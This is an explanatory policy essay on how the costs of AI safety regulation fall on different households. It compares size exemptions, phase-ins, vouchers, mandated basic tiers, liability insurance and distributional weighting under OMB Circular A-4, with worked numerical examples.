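Limiting a duty to large developers spares small developers' customers the cost. California's SB 53 does this by reserving its fuller duties for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Such a limit may also make large developers pay more of the cost out of profits, since they can't easily raise prices when their rivals are exempt, as Detroit's carmakers found under the early fuel-economy standards. The exemption fails if a small company releases a dangerous model, which is a realistic worry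 when small companies can copy abilities from large companies' models.

A longer phase-in postpones both the cost and the protection. Delaying the $1 billion-a-year rule by two years saves $2 billion but leaves everyone without its protection for that time. AI developers release new models every few months, so they need the extra time less than carmakers do. Waiting might still help if compliance is getting cheaper, as happened with safety filters, but developers have less reason to look for cheaper methods before they have to comply. Delays also tend to grow, as with NHTSA's overdue rule on detecting drunk drivers.

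### Protecting poorer users' access

Income-tested vouchers help people pay for the rule without changing it. Covering the $12.50 charge for every AI-using household in the poorest fifth would cost $135 million a year, plus administration. Providing a full $240 subscription to every household in that fifth would cost about $6.5 billion, more than six times the cost of the rule.

The closest precedent is probably the Affordable Connectivity Program, which took up to $30 a month off internet bills for most participating American households. About 23 million households joined, fewer than half of those eligible. The program ran out of money in 2024 and Congress didn't renew its funding, so those households went back to paying full price or lost their connection. Vehicle grants and converter coupons also failed to reach some households and ran out of money.

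Conrad and Graham describe a cheaper variation from Los Angeles, which used $1.6 million of state money to place 100 shared electric and hybrid cars in low-income areas. That is $16,000 per car, or about $230 for each of the 7,000 households the program aimed to serve. A public library that offers a good AI model would work similarly. Sharing suits people who need the product occasionally, but not people who need it all day for work.

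A government could instead require companies to offer a cheap basic tier. Since January 2025, New York has required most internet providers to offer low-income households a plan for $15 or $20 a month. AT&T responded by withdrawing its wireless home internet service from the state. A company that stays can still comply by offering a service so poor that few people want it.

AI developers already offer free plans, so a requirement to offer them would mainly stop developers from withdrawing or shrinking them. If an answer costs $0.002 to produce, as in the earlier example, 20 answers a day would cost up to $14.60 per person per year, which is more than the safety rule costs per user household. The requirement would also have to give the free plans the same safeguards as the paid ones, or poorer people would have access without the protection.

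Business customers could fund a basic tier. For decades, American regulators let phone companies charge businesses more than households for a local line, and profits from long-distance calls helped keep local service cheap. This cross-subsidy broke down when competitors such as MCI offered businesses cheaper long-distance calls. An AI developer that overcharged businesses would face similar competition, particularly from open-weight models.

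The US now charges all phone companies a percentage of their interstate and international revenue to support service for poor and rural customers. Customers can't avoid the charge by switching companies, but they can by switching to a kind of service it doesn't cover. As the revenue subject to the charge shrank, the rate rose from about 6% in 2000 to more than 30% in the 2020s. Companies mostly pass the charge on to their customers, so poor customers pay some of it too.

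### Making developers liable for harm

Under liability, a developer pays after its product hurts someone. If the developer must also carry insurance, the insurer has a reason to charge careless developers more, and there is money to compensate victims who win their cases. American nuclear power works roughly this way under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. The owner of a large reactor must buy private insurance, currently $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, all the reactor owners contribute to a shared fund, which brings the total available to around $16 billion.

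The owners owe nothing beyond that sum, and Congress decides what happens if the harm exceeds it. Liability for AI has the same gap even without a legal cap. A company worth $5 billion that causes $50 billion of harm can pay at most a tenth of it, so liability gives it the weakest incentive to prevent the worst harms, which matter most for safety policy. Insurers may also refuse to cover AI risks. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI.

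Liability costs users little at first, apart from the premium included in the product's price, and it doesn't restrict access. It works less well for poor victims, because courts base part of an award on lost earnings. Someone on a low wage therefore receives less for the same injury, and a lawyer has less reason to take the case.

### Working out who gains and who loses

To choose sensibly between these options, an agency needs to know how each one affects different households. In a distributional analysis, the analyst divides people into groups, usually by income, and estimates what share of each cost and benefit reaches each group after prices, wages and profits have adjusted.

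Resources for the Future, a research organisation, modelled how emissions standards that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had proposed for new passenger vehicles would affect different consumers, which EPA hadn't quantified. In its model, the standards were worth about $2,500 to the average new-car-buying household with an income below $44,000, and less to richer buyers. Manufacturers would lose about $5 billion in profits because competition would keep them from passing on all their costs. EPA had assumed that they would pass on everything.

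Buyers will pay only about $35 for a $100 saving in fuel, and poorer buyers will pay even less. The model assumes they are making a mistake. If some of them are simply short of cash, the standards help them less than the model implies. The estimate also leaves out people who buy used vehicles.

Conrad and Graham propose a simpler test. Each new car rule would include a finding on whether it makes poor people better or worse off, judged by their own preferences. If the rule would make them worse off, the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal regulation, would make the agency consider other designs for the rule. Agencies would also have to start collecting income data.

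Suppose the $1 billion rule reduces everyone's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million. Using the earlier values of a statistical life (VSL), that reduction is worth about $5.40 to someone living alone on $18,125. With the flat charge, the poorest fifth pay $5.00 on average, so a group of such people would gain an average of 40 cents each and the rule would pass the test. But those who use AI would pay $12.50 and lose about $7, while the others would pay nothing and gain $5.40. With general taxation, the average cost falls to 37 cents and hardly anyone in the group loses. The test is good, but the agency should report how many poor households lose as well as the average gain or loss.

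### The weights in Circular A-4

Conrad and Graham's test assesses poor households separately, whereas distributional weights account for fairness in the total of gains and losses. Each weight is a multiplier that counts a dollar gained or lost by a poorer person for more than a richer person's dollar, on the grounds that the poorer person needs it more.

In November 2023 OMB revised Circular A-4, its guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, and allowed them to use this formula:

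weight = (median income of the group ÷ US median income)^−1.4

The exponent of 1.4 means that when income rises by 1%, the value of an extra dollar falls by about 1.4%. With a US median income of $80,000, a household with an income of $18,125 gets a weight of (18,125 ÷ 80,000)^−1.4, or about 8. A household with an income of $286,188 gets a weight of about 0.17.

Before weighting, a flat charge costs these two households $14.63 in total, and a charge on profits costs them $31.85. The weights reverse the order, with the flat charge counting as about $42 and the charge on profits as about $8.

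The weight for a very poor household depends heavily on the exponent. *Distributional weighting in benefit–cost analysis is practical and effective* (Acland, 2025) gives a range of 1.2 to 2.0 from recent research, which puts the weight at an income of $18,125 between 6 and 19. Acland, who supports weighting, would cap weights at 5 and 0.2 so that effects on the very poor don't overwhelm effects on everyone else. Acland admits the caps are arbitrary, but analysts could at least agree to use the same ones.

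Acland also shows how common shortcuts bias the result. Measuring income before tax and benefits makes poor households look poorer than they are, so their weights come out too high. Using one weight for a whole income group, based on its middle income, makes the weight too low. Under OMB's formula, two households with incomes of $20,000 and $60,000 have weights of about 7.0 and 1.5, which average 4.2, but the weight at $40,000 is only 2.6. Data on individual households avoid this second problem, though they rarely cover exactly the people a rule affects.

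The circular exempted risks of death from the weights. A $100 cost to a household earning $25,000 could count as roughly $500, while the value of saving a life in that household stayed the same as in any other. Weighting could therefore make a safety rule look worse if poor people paid for it, which would surprise anyone who expected the weights to favour protecting the poor. That isn't necessarily wrong, since a uniform value of a statistical life (VSL) already values poor people's safety at more than they would pay for it themselves.

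Many specialists disliked the weights, and all the past presidents of the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis signed a letter against them. Cordes (2026), in *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, objects that a single weighted total mixes two questions, whether a rule is efficient and whether it is fair. Cordes would report the unweighted result, show separately who gains and who loses, and leave the weighing to politicians. The final circular partly met this objection by making unweighted figures the agencies' primary estimates.

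The weights had little time to affect regulation. Acland worked on the first weighted analysis to appear in the Federal Register, for the Food and Drug Administration in 2024. On 31 January 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (White House, 2025), which directed OMB to revoke the 2023 circular and restore the 2003 version. Cordes confirms that the 2003 version is the guiding document again. Under that version, agencies can still describe how costs and benefits fall on different groups, and Conrad and Graham think their test is consistent with it.

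The same order makes any such analysis matter less. For each new regulation, agencies must offset its costs and identify ten existing regulations to repeal. The Cato Institute's *Another Trump Turn from Reaganism* argues that this effectively replaces a cost-benefit test for new rules. A $1 billion cost needs the same offset whether it falls on shareholders or on people earning $18,000 a year. The order targets private compliance spending, so tests that the government pays for might need no offset. It also exempts national security regulations, which could cover some AI rules.

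### Should rules try to be fair at all?

Many economists think agencies should choose the most efficient rule and leave fairness to taxes and benefits. Conrad and Graham want agencies to look after the poor, but they concede that, according to a well-developed literature, tax policy does this more efficiently.

If a safety feature costs $470 and is worth $100 to a household with an income of $25,000, a weight of 4.7 on the household's benefit would be enough to justify the feature if middle-income people paid for it. But if the middle-income people gave the household $200 in cash instead, the household would be $100 better off than with the feature, and they would save $270.

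Taxes discourage work, so the cash costs more than $200, but a rule that redistributes money discourages work too, as Hemel (2024) explains in *Redistributive Regulations and Deadweight Loss*. If a rule's net benefits shrink as people earn more, they gain less from earning more, exactly as if their income tax had gone up. Car safety standards can have this effect by making cars more expensive, or by protecting pedestrians, who tend to be poorer.

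Hemel would estimate the loss with a method from tax economics:

lost tax revenue = tax rate × income × responsiveness × percentage fall in take-home share

A rule that takes $1 of net benefit from people for every extra $1,000 they earn works like raising a 30% tax rate to 30.1%. People keep 69.9 cents of an extra dollar instead of 70, a fall of 0.14%. If their taxable income falls by a quarter of that percentage, someone on $100,000 earns $36 less and pays $11 less tax. The rule has taken $100 from that person, and redistributing it has cost the public another $11. A tax that redistributed the same amount would also cost about $11, but without any waste from the rule's design.

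But a rule that helps people because of something they can't change by earning less, such as a disability, doesn't discourage work in this way. Hemel thinks an agency that counts the gains from redistribution must also count the losses, which isn't an argument against weights as such. The 2023 circular ignored the losses, and Hemel thought this would leave rules open to challenge in court.

The case for fair rules starts from the fact that usually nobody compensates the people who lose when an agency adopts an efficient rule. Congress won't pass a bill to repay AI users $12.50, nor will it after the tenth such rule, when they are paying $125. Even compensation that Congress has promised doesn't always last. A programme for workers who lost their jobs to imports began in 1962 but has been closed to new groups of workers since 2022. On this view, the choice is often between a slightly wasteful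 rule that spares poor people and an efficient rule that leaves them poorer.

Official analysis can also leave out the loss. Leiserson points out in *Reforming regulation* that standard cost-benefit analysis counts a transfer as zero, because one person's loss cancels another's gain. When the Trump administration moved to undo part of a crackdown on tax avoidance by large partnerships, its analysis counted $163 million in paperwork savings but ignored the lost tax revenue. The whole crackdown was expected to raise over $100 billion in a decade. Leiserson's proposal is about tax and benefit rules, not product safety, but a standard analysis would likewise leave out the effect of moving the $1 billion from shareholders to AI users.

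Cash payments would also be poorly targeted. Sending $5 to every household in the poorest fifth would cost $135 million and match their average burden from the flat charge. But households that use AI would still be $7.50 short, while the rest would get $5 for a charge they never paid.

This is a strong reason not to assume that compensation will arrive, but it isn't evidence that agencies will do better. The 2023 weights lasted less than 15 months, whereas the earned income tax credit has supported low-paid workers since 1975. Elected politicians also have a better claim than regulators to decide how much to redistribute, and they can undo a generous rule by cutting benefits elsewhere.

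People who prioritize efficiency and people who prioritize fairness disagree most when fairness is expensive. If income checks for the flat charge cost $200 million a year, it would be cheaper to leave the charge alone and send every poor household $5, but this helps only if the money is actually sent. When two designs give the same protection at about the same cost, even someone who cares only about efficiency has no reason to object to the one that burdens the poor less.

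A flat charge is an inefficient way to fund AI testing. The tests cost the same however many people use the model, so if the charge drives away a light user, that person loses the benefit of the model and almost no money is saved. General taxation avoids this problem, but it discourages work. It also means developers don't pay for the risks they create, which is the best reason to make them pay at least part of the bill.
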